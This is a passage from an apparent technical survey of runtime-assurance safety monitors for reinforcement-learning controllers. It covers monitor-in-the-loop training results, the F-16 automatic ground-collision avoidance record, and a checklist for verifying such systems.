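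In a 7.5-lap test on a simulated racing car, proving a larger neighbourhood at once required fewer proofs, but more of the proof attempts failed.

| Size of the neighbourhood | Backup takeovers | Successful extensions of the recoverable set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 123 | 2,945 |
| 0.5 | 142 | 1,329 |
| 0.75 | 189 | 1,133 |
| 1.0 | 268 | 803 |

Checking a command against the known set takes about 10 milliseconds, but a new proof can take up to a second. On a real robot, the backup controller would have to drive while the proof runs, unless engineers collected the states and ran the proofs overnight.

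### Training with the monitor in the loop

A policy that has learned to respect the monitor's limits causes fewer takeovers. Training with the monitor switched on may teach a policy to do this, but the policy may also come to depend on the monitor. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies to test for this dependence in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They found that it sometimes forms, partly by chance, since policies that differed only in their random starting values turned out differently.

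In one task, a simulated spacecraft has to dock with another while staying below a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. Policies trained without a penalty for interventions docked in 92% of runs when a monitor that simulated the backup controller was on, and in 34% when it was off.

The success rate can also hide a dependence. The next table shows results on the same task for policies trained with PPO, using a monitor that checks an explicit formula. Each row is an average over ten policies.

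| Training | Success, monitor on (%) | Success, monitor off (%) | Interventions per run, monitor on | Violations per run, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 59.6 | 47.4 | 269 | 132 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 67.2 | 68.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 85.3 | 83.2 | 242 | 155 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88.2 | 89.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Monitor, policy learns from the corrected commands | 0 | 0 | 371 | 18 |

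The policies trained with a monitor but no penalty docked almost as often when the monitor was off, but they broke the speed limit in about two-thirds of their steps. Adding a small penalty for each intervention during training nearly eliminated these violations. Training on the monitor's corrected commands failed. The monitor overrode the resulting policies in almost every step. With the monitor off, they broke the limit from the start, and their runs ended after about 18 steps. Phan and colleagues had a similar result with their pendulum.

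Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward matters more than safe exploration, and that training with only a penalty for violations was the most reliable method overall. If training itself must be safe, they recommend using the monitor and penalizing interventions. They also found that switching to a backup suited learning better than filters that adjust each command. They attribute this to the switch intervening only at the last moment, which lets the policy gather more varied experience.

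*CBF-RL* (2025) reports the same pattern for a filter that adjusts commands. In 1,000 random test environments, a simulated robot trained with the filter alone reached its goal in 98.8% of runs with the filter on and in 38.7% with it off. A robot trained with no safety measures succeeded in 51.4%. Adding a penalty whenever the filter intervened during training raised the success rate with the filter off to 92.7%.

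A policy that depends on its monitor need not perform worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained with an ideal monitor can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy, provided the same monitor stays on after training. An ideal monitor passes every command that leaves some way of staying safe, so any command the best safe policy would use reaches the motors, and the policy in training can learn it as usual.

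A real Simplex monitor rejects some safe commands because its backup can't recover from every state that another controller could recover from. The theorem also doesn't account for how often the monitor intervenes, so a policy that relies on constant overrides can be optimal in this sense. Such a policy would be a poor choice for a robot whose backup sometimes starts late, as it did in SOTER's simulated flights.

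Later studies also keep the monitor in training. In *FAITH* (2026), a policy trained without the filter performed worse because it had not adapted to the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the policy also chooses how long to wait before its next command. On a simulated cart-pole, removing the monitor and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds, and the state strayed farther from its target.

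### The F-16's field record

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system entered service in late 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The latter also reports that 75% of F-16 fatalities happen when a working aircraft flies into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these.

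The designers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system were especially concerned about needless interventions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had already had six warning systems that left the accident rate unchanged. They couldn't help an unconscious pilot, and they often warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. The designers concluded that the new system had to take control itself and be "nuisance free". A robot's operators can likewise switch off a monitor that intervenes needlessly.

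Flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If the pull-ups were independent trials, they would support an upper bound of 0.18% on the failure rate. But pull-ups on the same flight share an aircraft, weather and terrain. If only the flights count as independent, the bound is about 3%.

Edwards Air Force Base, which tests the aircraft, reports that engineers later adjusted the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude margins. The changes extended the protection and made needless activations less likely. The 1,670 pull-ups came before these changes, so they tested an earlier version of the switching rule.

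A count of saved pilots doesn't show how many pull-ups were needless or how long the pilots took to regain control. That time can be long if a pilot is unconscious, as in the 2016 recovery.

### A checklist for judging a finished system

1. List the safety requirement, the operating conditions and every assumption of the proof, including the largest sensor error and the weakest braking.
2. Check that the backup can recover, within the motors' limits, from every state in which the monitor may call on it. Include the state after the policy's first command on regaining control.
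3. Measure the longest delay between a sensor reading and the backup's first command, with the computer fully loaded, and compare it with the look-ahead in the takeover condition.
4. Inject faults into the policy from the worst starting positions. Accept no violations.
5. Break each assumption of the proof in small steps and record where safety fails.
6. Follow the robot after each takeover. Look for rapid switching and for places where it gets stuck.
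7. Compare the whole system with the policy alone and the backup alone, on all the measures in the first table of this section and in the same scenarios.
8. Count the takeovers that tested the switch, and use 3/n to see what failure rate they support. Start again after every change to the policy, monitor or backup that could affect the result.
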